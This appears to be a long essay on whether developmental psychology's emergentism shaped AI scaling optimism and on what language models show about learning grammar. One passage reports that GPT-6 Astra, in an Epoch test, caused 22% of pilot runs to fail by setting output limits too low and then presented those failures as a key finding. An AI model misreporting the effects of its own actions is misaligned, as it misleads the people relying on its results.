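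Two other tests show a similar gap. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to discover a training technique as good as a recently published one they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the published technique's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to choose better questions.

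These results do not show that such networks can master only language. Epoch applies the standard of a specialist research organisation, which most people would also fail to meet. It has also raised that standard, dropping a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time. But given the results, "general competence" is a misleading phrase if it suggests a single quantity that rises evenly. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that even among the strongest models, the best at mathematics was not the best at software engineering.

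### What reinforcement adds

Current systems also learn by reinforcement, so these successes do not show that prediction alone is enough. After a model has learned to predict text, its developers have it attempt many problems. A program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to years of work on both methods and on alignment. Elman's networks received no rewards, and their predictions did not affect the next input.

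Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's performance. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had used this method to raise a model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%, without first showing the model worked examples of reasoning.

But the ability might have been there already. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in only 1% of its attempts. The chance that it succeeds at least once in 256 attempts is

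$$1-0.99^{256}\approx 92\%$$

If a model can already solve a problem occasionally and reinforcement learning raises its success rate to 90%, a test that allows one attempt will seem to show a new ability. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues found that models without reinforcement learning matched or beat their reinforced versions when both had many attempts. Later that year, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported that a model given longer reinforcement learning solved problems that the original model failed on every attempt. Training on prediction probably supplies much of the ability and reinforcement learning makes it reliable, but how much each contributes is unsettled and may vary by task.

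Reinforcement might also explain the uneven results. A proof is either valid or not, which gives a clear score to learn from, but the choice of a research question is much harder to score.

### Growth and its cost

Competence has continued to rise so far. Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's capability index, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe as higher than expected from the earlier trend. This supports the forecast of scaling optimists, but it doesn't show that size and data caused the rise. Successive models also differ in design and reinforcement training, and developers seldom publish enough detail to separate the causes.

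Whether the required scale is within reach depends on prices and factories, about which the study of children has nothing to offer. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months. The re-estimated Chinchilla equation gives a sense of what that buys. If a developer divides its computation *C* in the best way between model size and data, the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks like this, where *E* is the part that it cannot:

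$$L-E\;\propto\;C^{-0.178}$$

Halving it takes $2^{1/0.178}$, or about 49 times the computation. That is 5.6 doublings, which would take a little over four years if the largest training runs grow as fast as new capacity. This is expensive but possible, at least for a while. But nobody knows what loss corresponds to general competence, or whether any does, so we don't know how far the loss would have to fall.

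### Bodies and experiments

Emergentists thought the body helps shape development, and one of their best examples is infant stepping. Newborns make stepping movements when someone holds them upright, but stop after about two months. Psychologists had attributed this to the maturing brain. In 1984 Esther Thelen and colleagues lowered infants into water, which supported their legs, and the infants stepped more. Adding small weights to the infants' legs made them step less. Their legs had apparently been getting heavier faster than they were getting stronger. An explanation based only on the brain would have missed this cause. Training a network on text alone therefore leaves out the body, which emergentists considered essential to development.

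Pietro Perona, who studies computer vision at Caltech, made a more specific objection at a panel that an MIT research centre, CBMM (2023), hosted. Correlations are enough for prediction, Perona said, but anyone who wants to change the world has to understand causes, which takes experiments. A barometer illustrates the difference. A low reading makes a storm likely, but pushing the needle down does not:

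$$P(\text{storm}\mid\text{needle is low})>P(\text{storm}\mid\text{someone pushes the needle down})=P(\text{storm})$$

A learner that only watches barometers and weather cannot be sure of this. Perona added that no machine came close to even a "lousy biologist" at planning and interpreting experiments.

One reply is that text contains the results of millions of experiments people have done, along with explanations of what they mean. Another is that current systems do act, at least on computers, where they can change a line of code, run the program and check the result. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra completes 72.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary software.

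Hall and Myers's results show that Perona's claim about machines is dated, but some of the weakness remains. In Epoch's October test, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Hong and colleagues report that it then presented these failures, an effect of its own intervention, as a key finding about what those models could do.

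An audience member at the CBMM panel pointed out that brains evolved to control movement, whereas AI had acquired language first and was nowhere near producing a robot plumber. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, answered that text was plentiful and robots were expensive, so nobody had the data to train large networks for them. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agreed and suggested simulations and large groups of robots as sources of data. If they are right, the obstacle is the cost of getting data, not the kind of learner. One learner could then still master many domains, but it is less certain that the necessary scale can be reached in all of them.

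### Learning from other people

How much infants learn from speech depends on how they hear it. In 2003 Patricia Kuhl and colleagues exposed nine-month-old American infants to Mandarin in 12 short sessions. Infants who played with a live speaker learned to distinguish two Mandarin sounds, while those who saw or heard recordings of the same speakers showed no measurable learning. The difference may be that a live speaker responds to the child. In 2014 Sarah Roseberry and colleagues found that two-year-olds learned new verbs over a live video call but not from a recording.

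This is a serious problem for treating a language model as a theory of how children learn, but a less serious one for a forecast about machines. An infant may ignore a television, but a network in training processes every token it receives and adjusts its connections accordingly. Text also carries a good deal of information about intentions. For example, knowing why people carry umbrellas helps in predicting what follows "She took an umbrella because".

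Hassabis also replied at the panel that models gain some of that grounding because developers also train them on people's judgements of their answers, and those people have bodies and live in the world. This is plausible, but a rater supplies only approval or disapproval. That is much less than a child gets when a parent names a dog they are both looking at, because the child can see what the word refers to.

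### Pre-training as evolution

Language models need much more language than children do. A common reply is that this comparison is unfair because evolution shaped the child's brain over hundreds of millions of years. On this view, a model's pre-training, the long first stage in which it learns by predicting text, should count as its evolution as well as its childhood.

At the CBMM panel, Geoffrey Hinton argued that people learn quickly because they have a rich set of prior expectations, and that a machine can acquire one too. People used to compare how much MIT students and untrained networks could learn from a few examples. If the network has already learned from a great deal of text, he said, the difference on a new task is much smaller.

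This reply works well for machines, but it fits poorly with emergentism. Evolution has to pass everything through the genome, which holds about six billion bits. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, hold 2.8 trillion bits, over 400 times as many. Pre-training also sets connection strengths directly, which *Rethinking Innateness* says genes do not do in the cortex. A pre-trained model therefore starts each new task with something very like the representational innateness that the book rejected. In 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador drew a nearly opposite lesson from evolution, arguing that animals depend heavily on inborn wiring and that AI researchers should study how so small a genome can specify it.

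The analogy also leaves out culture. Models learn from text full of English and algebra, which played no part in our ancestors' evolution. Hassabis compared the internet to the coal and oil that powered the Industrial Revolution, a store that happened to be there when engineers needed it. On this view, much of a model's competence comes from what people had already worked out and written down. That helps explain why models learn so much from prediction, and it gives reason to doubt that prediction alone will keep improving them once they have trained on most of that text.

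### Two people and the same evidence

An invented example shows how a view about language can affect expectations of general AI. Ana likes emergentism and gives a 70% chance to the first step, that a learner can acquire language without inborn grammar. Ben leans towards nativism and gives it 20%. Both then see a language model write fluent prose, and both judge this four times likelier if the claim is true. Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds by four:

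$$\text{Ana: }\frac{0.7}{0.3}\times4\approx9.3,\ \text{or about }90\%\qquad\text{Ben: }\frac{0.2}{0.8}\times4=1,\ \text{or }50\%$$

Ana and Ben have responded equally well to the same evidence and still disagree. Ben has moved further in percentage points, but a stranger meeting them now might think Ana is more perceptive. A second, independent result of the same strength would bring Ben to 80%, above Ana's starting point. Ana's background therefore had less effect than two such results would have. If emergentism influenced AI researchers in this way, it would mostly have made them optimistic earlier than their colleagues.

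Forecasts of general AI change less than this. If Ana and Ben both give general AI a 40% chance of arriving within ten years if the first step is true, and 10% if it is false, their overall forecasts are 31% and 16% before the evidence and about 37% and 25% afterwards. The 40% matters more than their confidence in the first step, because it depends on their views of the other four steps. Someone who shares Ana's 90% confidence about language but replaces the 40% with 15% would forecast about 15% overall, well below Ben.

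Ben could also refuse to multiply by four. If he takes the first step as a claim about children, he may think that a machine with vastly more text would write fluently whether or not children have inborn grammar. He would then stay at 20% after seeing the evidence, and he can still expect general AI as early as Ana does.

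## Documents and testimony: who drew the conclusion

If emergentism made some AI researchers optimistic about scaling, there should be evidence of it in the networks they built, the work they cited and the reasons they have given for their optimism. This evidence varies in value, because researchers can adopt a design from another field without adopting the ideas that inspired it, and people who turned out to be right may remember being more confident than they were.

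### What engineers took from Elman

Four papers link Elman's 1990 network to current language models: one by Yoshua Bengio in 2003, one by Tomáš Mikolov in 2010, and two by Ilya Sutskever, in 2011 and 2014, all written with colleagues.

| Paper | What the network used to make each prediction | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Elman, 1990 | The current word and its own last hidden state | 27,354 words of artificial sentences |
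| Bengio, 2003 | Up to five preceding words | About 14 million words of news |
| Mikolov, 2010 | The current word and its own last hidden state | Up to 6.4 million words of news |
| Sutskever, 2011 | The current character and its own last hidden state | About 100 million characters |
| Sutskever, 2014 | An English sentence and the French words produced so far | 12 million pairs of sentences |

Bengio and colleagues started from a problem in statistics. A table that gave the probability of every sequence of ten words, from a vocabulary of 100,000, would need this many entries:

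$$100{,}000^{10}=10^{50}$$

No collection of text could fill it. Their network instead learned a list of numbers for each word, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. Training on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" would therefore also raise the probability it gave to "A dog was running in a room". Bengio and colleagues credited Hinton with the idea of such distributed representations. Their network was not recurrent and had the kind of fixed window that Elman had objected to. They wrote that they wanted to push earlier neural-network work on language to a large scale, and training on the news text took about three weeks on 40 processors.

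Mikolov and colleagues borrowed Elman's design, which they called a "simple recurrent neural network or Elman network", because it was easy to build and train. In one test of speech recognition, it got about 18% fewer words wrong than a standard model that counted word sequences in the same text. They hoped to end the belief that collecting more text was the only good way to improve a language model, which is almost the opposite of an argument for scaling.

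Sutskever, James Martens and Hinton came closer to scaling optimism in 2011, nine years before the scaling laws. They trained a network with 1,500 hidden units to predict text one character at a time. Futrell and Mahowald quote some of its output, including "The wild pasteured with consistent street forests". The three researchers were nevertheless impressed, and they suggested at the end of their paper that brute force alone might produce something better if anyone could train a network with billions of connections. This is the clearest early statement of the idea among these papers, and it was based on their network's performance, not on how children learn.

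The 2014 paper, by Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, described a translation system with 384 million parameters. It used a recurrent design from 1997 called long short-term memory, which has extra controls over what the network keeps and forgets. Reading the English sentences backwards raised the system's score on a standard 100-point measure of translation from 25.9 to 30.6, because it put the first English words close to the first French ones. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues had the same difficulty with memory more than 20 years earlier, and also found that changing the input could help.

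Engineers used Elman's network, or close variants of it, to recognise speech and translate sentences for about a decade, until transformers replaced them. They could do this without any opinion about innate grammar.

### Hinton's quarrel with Chomsky

Hinton rejected Chomsky's claim that language is innate before there was an emergentist movement. In an oral history for the University of Edinburgh (2024), he recalls that before starting his doctorate in 1972 he worked as a research assistant on a study testing the claim, which he "always thought was a rubbish theory". The children in the study, aged three to five, wore radio microphones at home, and the researchers collected about a sixth of a million utterances, but nobody knew how to analyse them.

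At Edinburgh he planned to build a program called LUDWIG, short for "Language Understanding Device Without Innate Grammar". His supervisor, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, had recently given up on neural networks and kept telling him he was taking the wrong approach. The computer had 64 kilobytes of memory, which about 40 researchers shared. Another adviser eventually suggested trying something simpler, such as recognising handwriting.

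Hinton returned to language in 1985 with a network that learned about two imaginary families, one English and one Italian. Each family had 12 members, and their trees had the same shape. The network had 104 facts to learn, each made up of a person, a relationship and a second person, such as "Colin", "has aunt" and "Jennifer". It received the first two and had to produce the third.

After training on 100 of the facts, the network got all four of the others right in one run and three in another. Guessing among the 24 people would rarely have produced even one correct answer. The network had only six hidden units to represent each person, and these came to stand for features such as nationality, generation and branch of the family, though the input specified none of them.

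Hinton thought this reconciled two theories of meaning: that a word's meaning is a set of features, and that it lies in the word's relations to other words. His network stored features, but it learned them by predicting relations. R&D World quotes him as saying he introduced the model "as a theory of how people learn what words mean" and not as a technology.

According to the University of Oxford's page for the *Romanes Lecture* (2024), Hinton was the first to use back-propagation to learn such representations of words. In the lecture, he presented today's language models as descendants of the 1985 network. According to the blog post *Hinton on Chomsky* (2024), he also attacked Chomsky for persuading people that language isn't learned, a claim he called "just a completely crazy thing to say". His criticism is unfair to most nativists, who accept that children learn a great deal about their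 language.

A theory of how people learn therefore did pass into AI, through Hinton and then Bengio. But it came from the research programme of the mid-1980s, which Elman also drew on, and Hinton's network was five years older than *Finding Structure in Time*.

Hinton based his optimism about scale more on the brain than on child development. At the CBMM panel he said that people had explored neural networks only because of neuroscience, since nobody would otherwise have expected large networks of simple units to do complicated things. In MIT Technology Review's *AI pioneer Geoff Hinton* (2020), he predicted that deep learning would be able to do everything, and noted that the brain has about 100 trillion synapses, roughly 570 times as many as GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. But he thought the field needed "quite a few conceptual breakthroughs" as well as far larger networks, so he did not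 think scale alone would be enough.

Hinton also told the panel that he had once asked Steven Pinker whether scientists who understood everything about a rat would be more than halfway to understanding human intelligence. Pinker thought they would be much less than halfway. In *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), Rumelhart and McClelland had discussed a similar question, why people are smarter than rats if networks like theirs explain human thought. They answered that people have much more cortex, live among other people and have cultural tools for organising their thoughts. That is roughly a larger network and richer data, which is close to what scaling optimists later asked for. The passage appeared ten years before *Rethinking Innateness*.

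### Sutskever and the speed of neurons

Sutskever, who was Hinton's student, has explained in more detail than most why he expected large networks to succeed. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever* episode, which he recorded shortly before the pandemic, he gave an argument that goes like this:

- Neurons are slow, and in 100 milliseconds each may fire only about ten times.
- People can recognise an object in about 100 milliseconds.
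- The brain must therefore recognise objects in about ten steps, with a great many neurons working at once in each step.
- If artificial units are roughly like neurons, an artificial network with ten layers can recognise objects too, provided that its connections have the right strengths.

The argument predates Sutskever's use of it. He told Beyer in a 2015 interview, *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, that he had seen it in a paper from the early 1980s. This was probably a 1982 paper by Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard, which helped give connectionism its name. They calculated that a task taking a few hundred milliseconds, at a few milliseconds per step, allows about 100 steps.

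The argument does not concern children or grammar, and it covers only tasks that people can do in a fraction of a second. It also does not guarantee that training will find the right connection strengths. For that, Sutskever relied on experiments. In 2010 Martens trained a ten-layer network from scratch, and Sutskever recalls thinking "this is it". His main remaining doubt was whether there would be enough computing power. Then Alex Krizhevsky wrote very fast code for training networks on graphics chips, and in 2012 he, Sutskever and Hinton won a well-known image-recognition contest by 10.8 percentage points.

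The comparison between units and neurons is rough. In 2021 David Beniaguev and colleagues found that an artificial network needed five to eight layers to reproduce the behaviour of a single, realistically simulated neuron from the cortex. By that measure, ten steps in the brain would correspond to 50 to 80 layers. This makes the task harder, but someone who expects computers to keep improving could accept this and remain optimistic.

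In December 2024 Sutskever looked back on the 2014 translation paper in a talk at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The blog post *Pre-Training-Is-Dead?* includes a partial transcript. He showed the concluding slide from his talk ten years earlier, where he had claimed that a very big dataset and a very big network guaranteed success. He then said that connectionism was the idea that had held up best. He argued that people who believe an artificial neuron is somewhat like a biological one can be confident that very large networks could do most of what humans do.

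That is the most direct testimony linking connectionism to scaling optimism, but he meant something much narrower by connectionism than Elman and Bates did. When an audience member asked about biological inspiration, he replied that it had been very modest and went no further than "Let's use neurons." The emergentists' main interests, such as the timing of development, the body and how children learn grammar, played no part in his argument.

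Sutskever's memories also need to be compared with what he said at the time. In 2024 he described the translation system as arguably the first of its kind whose makers really believed that good training would give them whatever they wanted. But in 2015 he told Beyer that unsupervised learning, in which nobody supplies the right answers, was "mysterious" and had not yet made a profound difference to any important application. The two statements are compatible because the translation system learned from sentences that people had already translated, whereas a system can learn to predict the next word of ordinary text without people supplying the answers. In 2015 Sutskever was confident about large networks and expected a breakthrough in unsupervised learning, but he did not say that it would come from next-word prediction.

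By 2017 Ilya Sutskever had evidence that learning to predict text might lead to understanding it. He, Alec Radford and Rafal Jozefowicz had trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, and found that one of its units tracked whether a review was favourable. In Clearer Thinking's *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022), he explained why prediction might lead to understanding, using the example of a mystery novel in which the detective is about to name the culprit. To predict the name well, a network would have to have followed the plot.

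The interviewer also asked him why OpenAI had believed in large networks when others had not. Sutskever said this was much harder to answer than why the others had doubted them. He thought people who work closely with a system feel its limitations so keenly that they underestimate what it could become.

### The idea of a single learning algorithm

Some AI researchers drew their optimism from evidence of the cortex's flexibility, which the emergentists had also used. Andrew Ng, who later co-founded the Google Brain research group, became interested in the hypothesis that most of the brain's cognition comes from a single learning algorithm. According to the forum post *Even when contrarians win, they lose*, he credits Jeff Hawkins with publicising the hypothesis and says that it drew him, as a young researcher, towards work that might lead to general AI.

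Hawkins, an inventor of handheld computers, had set out the hypothesis in his 2004 book *On Intelligence*. It goes back to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who argued in 1978 that the cortex looks much the same throughout and so may do much the same thing throughout. In his lectures, Ng supports the hypothesis with the kind of rewiring experiment that *Rethinking Innateness* used to argue against inborn representations.

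Ng also had evidence from machines. In 2011 he, Adam Coates and Honglak Lee compared several ways a network can learn to describe images, and found that the number of features it learned could matter as much as the method. But Ng didn't conclude that general AI was near, and he has told students that it might take decades or even centuries.

Jacob Cannell was much more optimistic. In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), Cannell argued that the genome specifies the brain's learning machinery, its rough architecture and a few simple circuits, while nearly everything else comes from experience. The essay contrasts this with the view that evolution filled the mind with separate programs for tasks such as recognising faces and choosing mates. Cannell's position is very close to that of *Rethinking Innateness*, but the essay doesn't mention Elman. It draws on Mountcastle, the rewired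 ferrets, blind people who learn to find their way by echoes, and then-recent successes in deep learning.

Cannell then did some rough arithmetic. A single graphics chip could train a network with about 10 billion connections, so one connection for every synapse in the brain would require:

$$\frac{10^{14}\ \text{synapses}}{10^{10}\ \text{connections per chip}}=10{,}000\ \text{chips}$$

A large organisation might soon be able to afford that many, so general AI "could be surprisingly close". The document is valuable because it predates the first GPT model by three years. Its argument goes from a learning brain to general machine intelligence, which is the inference the historical claim requires, but it is based on neuroscience and the price of chips. One reader objected that deep learning needed far more examples than people do, and that the same areas of the brain specialise in the same tasks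 in almost everyone.

Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning, has often recalled that as a student in France he read a book about a 1975 debate between Piaget and Chomsky about how children learn. One of the participants, Seymour Papert, described the perceptron as a simple machine that could learn, even though he and Minsky had published the best-known account of its limits. LeCun had never heard of such machines and began looking for everything he could find about them. Yet he has become one of the most prominent critics of the expectation that language models will reach human-level intelligence. He thinks machines must first learn how the physical world works, largely by observing it, as infants do.

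A pseudonymous blogger came from the opposite side of the dispute. As a teenager in the early 2000s, the blogger read Pinker and Marcus and concluded that nobody knew how to build a machine that could handle language. In 2019 GPT-2 plainly could, and the blogger gave most of the credit to the transformer architecture, citing Marcus's view that the right wiring matters.

About a year later, the blogger thought this much less likely. One of OpenAI's scaling papers had made it seem plausible that older recurrent networks would do about as well if they had far more data and computation. Another had found that transformers improve in much the same way on images, video and mathematics, so their design did not seem specially suited to language. The blogger had read nativist books but came to believe in scale because of these measurements, without help from the emergentists.

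### What emergentists and their allies expected

Most emergentists who discussed scaling were not among the first optimists about it, as they should have been if emergentism leads naturally to that optimism. Chater and colleagues supported statistical learning, but in 2006 they warned that connectionism scaled poorly and called it "no panacea". In 2011 Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues, who also emphasised learning from data, complained that connectionist models avoided the problem of how the mind represents rich knowledge. They pointed to a strong consensus that thought requires symbols and structures. Futrell and Mahowald, who quote both passages, say that the progress of language models after 2011 surprised "virtually everyone in the field".

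Elman wanted connectionist models to change in other ways. In a 2005 review of connectionist models of child development, he regretted that most of them were passive learners with no body and no social life. His later work concerned people's knowledge of everyday events, such as who usually does what in a restaurant. He and Ken McRae published a model in 2019 in which a recurrent network learned from small sets of such events rather than large amounts of text.

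Brian MacWhinney had long worked with Bates and edited an influential 1999 book on the emergence of language. He handled larger vocabularies by changing the network's design. In 2004 he, Ping Li and Igor Farkaš published a network that added units as it learned roughly 500 words from young children's vocabularies. Tomasello's emphasis on reading intentions gave him no reason to expect much from text alone.

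McClelland was more hopeful than most about learning. In a 2017 article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Brenden Lake, Tenenbaum and two colleagues argued that machines should start with something like an infant's basic grasp of objects and other minds. McClelland and three colleagues replied that a learner does need prior knowledge but can acquire it through earlier learning. Pre-training works roughly this way, and Hinton made the same point about language models six years later.

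A group at DeepMind also replied to the same article. Its lead author, Matthew Botvinick, had earlier worked with Plaut on simple recurrent networks that learned routine tasks, such as making coffee. Botvinick and his colleagues argued that machines should learn for themselves, with as little knowledge as possible built in by hand. These two replies are the best documentary evidence that the connectionist tradition helped to defend learning within AI before the scaling results appeared. But neither reply argued that training ever larger networks on text would be enough. In 2020 McClelland, with colleagues at DeepMind and elsewhere, wrote that language models also needed to take in the situations that language describes and to remember particular experiences.

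Outside psychology, Demis Hassabis also rejected innate grammar decades before he came to expect so much from text. At the CBMM panel, he said he had thought Chomsky "completely wrong" since his undergraduate days. But he added that five years before the panel, he and others would probably have argued that a machine needed contact with the real world, or a simulation of it, to learn abstract concepts. He said of learning from text, "It just turns out, there is this other way to do it."

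### Rival sources of optimism

Faster computers gave people reasons for optimism that had nothing to do with language. In the Edinburgh interview, Hinton recalls the dispute that followed a 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill that severely damaged British AI. Hinton thinks that Lighthill and his opponents both assumed computers would never become a million times faster, and that on this assumption Lighthill was right to be pessimistic about the AI of the time.

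Others counted on such growth. In 1998 Moravec estimated that a computer would need to carry out about 1,000 million instructions per second to do the work of a human retina, which weighs about 0.02 grams. The brain weighs about 1,500 grams, so he scaled the figure up:

$$1{,}000\times\frac{1{,}500}{0.02}=75\ \text{million}$$

Moravec rounded this to 100 trillion instructions per second and predicted that cheap computers would reach that speed in the 2020s. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has said that a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil persuaded him that computing power would keep growing exponentially. In 2011 Legg gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2028. Cannell also cited Kurzweil, along with the continuing improvement of graphics chips.

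Engineers who worked on language had their own reasons to trust data. In 1951, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, measured how predictable English is by asking people to guess the next letter of a text. Almost 40 years later, Elman gave a neural network a similar task. In the 1970s, Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM applied statistics to speech recognition and relied very little on linguistics.

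Hinton recalls that the success of such methods troubled Allen Newell, one of the founders of symbolic AI. Newell's university, Carnegie Mellon, had built an elaborate speech-recognition system full of expert knowledge, and a much simpler statistical model did better because it could learn.

Later results encouraged engineers to collect more text. In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill at Microsoft trained several kinds of program to choose between words that people often confuse, such as "then" and "than". They increased the training text from a million words to a billion, and the programs were still improving at the end. Three researchers at Google summed up the attitude in their 2009 article *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*.

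Work on speech recognition also led some people to the scaling laws. Dario Amodei, a physicist by training, worked on it at the Chinese company Baidu in 2014 and 2015, and he recalls noticing that results kept improving as he made the networks larger and trained them for longer on more data. In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu reported that error fell along a power law as data grew, in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech. By then Amodei was at OpenAI, where he co-wrote the 2020 scaling paper.

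The best-known statement of the general lesson is Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that researchers keep building human knowledge into their programs, and that simpler methods that make better use of growing computing power keep overtaking these programs. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. His argument resembles the emergentist case against building in knowledge, but his evidence was 70 years of AI research.

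Sutton studied psychology, but the part that influenced him most was research on how animals learn from rewards. He has also said that large language models may not be a good example of his lesson, because they learn by imitating what people have written rather than from their own experience. So someone can believe that general methods win as computers improve without believing in text prediction.

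### How well the record supports the claim

Recollections are weak evidence here because interviewers seek out people who turned out to be right, not a researcher who read Elman in 1995, decided that networks were too small to be useful and moved to another field. Famous scientists also tend to tell the story of an idea so that it leads to their own work. Citations understate such influences, because technical papers often leave them out. A fairer test would compare dated forecasts by AI researchers who knew the developmental work with forecasts by colleagues who did not. The cases here are too few and too well known to replace such a test.

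These documents still make it unlikely that optimism about scaling generally came directly from the developmental work of the 1990s. No AI researcher in them reasons from that work to the conclusion that larger networks and more data would produce general competence. Sutskever reasoned from the speed of neurons and from experiments, Cannell from the cortex and the power of chips, and Amodei from speech recognition. Some less prominent people could still have drawn the conclusion from the developmental work.

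There is better, though thin, support for the suggestion that emergentism made scaling easier to accept. McClelland and Botvinick came from the connectionist tradition and defended learned knowledge in 2017, when many cognitive scientists wanted more knowledge built in. But several people who knew that tradition well were slow to expect much from scale, and a reader of Pinker and Marcus changed sides within about a year of the scaling papers. Hinton and Hassabis had already rejected Chomsky's view for their own reasons, so the emergentists did not need to persuade them.

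A shared origin explains most of the record. Hinton belonged to the research group behind *Parallel Distributed Processing*, and his ideas about how networks represent words reached Bengio and then Sutskever. Elman and Bates took their methods from the same programme. Both the emergentists and the engineers therefore depended on work from the mid-1980s. Without *Rethinking Innateness*, however, Bengio would still have had Hinton's ideas about representation, and Sutskever would still have had his own argument about neurons and Krizhevsky's fast code.

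## Language models as a later test of the claims about language

The emergentists' writings made few people optimistic about scaling, but the networks that the optimists built still provide a test of what the emergentists said about language. A transformer starts with no grammar and learns by predicting text, much as Elman's networks did. If it acquires a rule of grammar, a learner can get that rule from text without being born knowing it. This doesn't show that children learn the rule the same way, or that they hear enough language to do so. Most of the arguments about what the models mean for linguistics concern these two questions.

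### Testing grammar with pairs of sentences

Futrell and Mahowald show why a model that knows English grammar need not give every grammatical sentence a higher probability than any ungrammatical one. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about $2^{-49}$ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about $2^{-55}$. The ungrammatical string is about 64 times more likely because its words are more common.

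Researchers therefore use minimal pairs, which differ in only one respect. The model reads "The keys to the cabinet", and they compare two probabilities:

$$P(\text{are}\mid\text{The keys to the cabinet})\quad\text{and}\quad P(\text{is}\mid\text{The keys to the cabinet})$$

A model that has learned agreement should give "are" a higher probability than "is" to match "keys", even though the noun nearest the verb is singular. A program that only counts sequences of up to four words can't do this, because "keys" and the verb never appear in the same sequence. One verb may be more common than the other, so researchers also run the comparison by keeping the verb the same and changing "keys" to "key".

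Futrell and Mahowald report that GPT-2 always gave the right verb a higher probability than the wrong one after a plural subject, and did so 79% of the time after a singular subject. When the verb was held constant, "is" was always more likely after a singular subject than after a plural one, and "are" was more likely after a plural subject in 95% of cases. People produce the right verb in about 85% of such sentences, so occasional errors don't distinguish the model from people.

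In 2016 Tal Linzen and colleagues found that recurrent networks handled subject-verb agreement well when trained specifically to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural, but much less well when trained only to predict the next word. Two years later Kristina Gulordava and colleagues got good results from next-word prediction alone. Their tests included grammatical nonsense in the style of "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", so that the network couldn't rely on which words usually go together. In Italian, its accuracy was about three percentage points below that of Italian speakers.

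### Questions and nested clauses

Agreement is a fairly simple rule, and linguists have been more interested in filler-gap dependencies. In "I know what the dog chased", for example, the filler "what" is the object of "chased" but comes before the verb, leaving a gap after it. A filler without a gap is ungrammatical ("I know what the dog chased the cat"), and so is a gap without a filler ("I know that the dog chased"). In 2018 Ethan Wilcox and colleagues found that recurrent networks had learned both halves of this pattern. After "what", the networks predicted a gap and gave a low probability to an object in its place.

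Nested clauses provide another test, which Elman had given his network on a much smaller scale. In "The painting that the artist painted deteriorated", each verb has to go with the right noun. A model that has lost track of the nesting should assign about as high a probability to "The painting that the artist deteriorated painted". Jennifer Hu and colleagues included such pairs in a broad set of tests in 2020, and GPT-2 did well on them. They also trained several kinds of network on between 1 million and 40 million words, and found that the kind of network affected its grammar much more than the amount of text did. That result fits the emphasis on architecture in *Rethinking Innateness* better than it fits the idea that only more data matters.

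Some constructions proved harder, such as "Which report did you file without reading?", where a single question phrase fills two gaps. In 2024 Nur Lan and colleagues found that several models, including some trained on far more text than a child hears, handled such sentences unreliably. The models were old even then, so the result is better evidence that such rules are hard to learn from text than that language models can never learn them.

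### Right answers for shallow reasons

A model can pass a grammar test without having learned the grammar. In 2019 Tom McCoy and colleagues tested models trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. Many accepted that "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The doctor paid the actor", apparently because the two sentences share nearly all their words. The models had scored well on the standard tests because that shortcut usually works there.

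Grammar tests have the same weakness. Futrell and Mahowald note that a program that only counts short word sequences does fairly well on parts of BLiMP, a widely used collection of minimal pairs. In those parts, the grammatical sentence often contains more familiar phrases, so a high score is weak evidence that a model has learned a grammatical rule.

The best way to rule out memorisation is to control the model's training text. Kabir Ahuja and colleagues trained transformers on English-like text in which every subject stood right next to its verb. The text fitted two rules equally well: the verb agrees with its subject, or it agrees with the noun just before it. The researchers then tested the models on sentences like "The key to the cabinets is on the table", where the two rules require different verbs. The models made the verb agree with the subject. Nothing in the training text favoured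 that choice, so they can't have memorised it.

Aditya Yedetore and colleagues got a less encouraging result in 2023 with one of the nativists' favourite examples. To turn "The boy who is smiling is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is", which belongs to the main clause. Networks trained on transcripts of speech to children behaved more as if the rule were to move the first "is". Yedetore and Najoung Kim later found that transformers were more likely to learn the correct kind of rule when their training data also represented what the sentences meant. A network can therefore learn a structural rule through prediction, but whether it does depends on the text and on what else it has to learn from.

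### Verbs and human judgements

Usage-based linguists care as much about the quirks of particular verbs as about general rules. For example, English speakers say "roll a ball" but not "laugh a man", even though they can say "make a man laugh". In 2024 Ben Ambridge and Liam Blything compared people's ratings of such sentences with the probabilities a version of GPT-3 gave them, and found a correlation of about 0.9. They argued that language models are better than theoretical linguists at explaining this part of grammar, because the linguists' theories either make no precise predictions or make them only after a lot of adjustment by hand.

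The correlation is impressive, but the model's preferences could match people's without having the same cause. GPT-3 learned from text written by people who already had these preferences, and that text may even have included linguistics papers that discuss such sentences.

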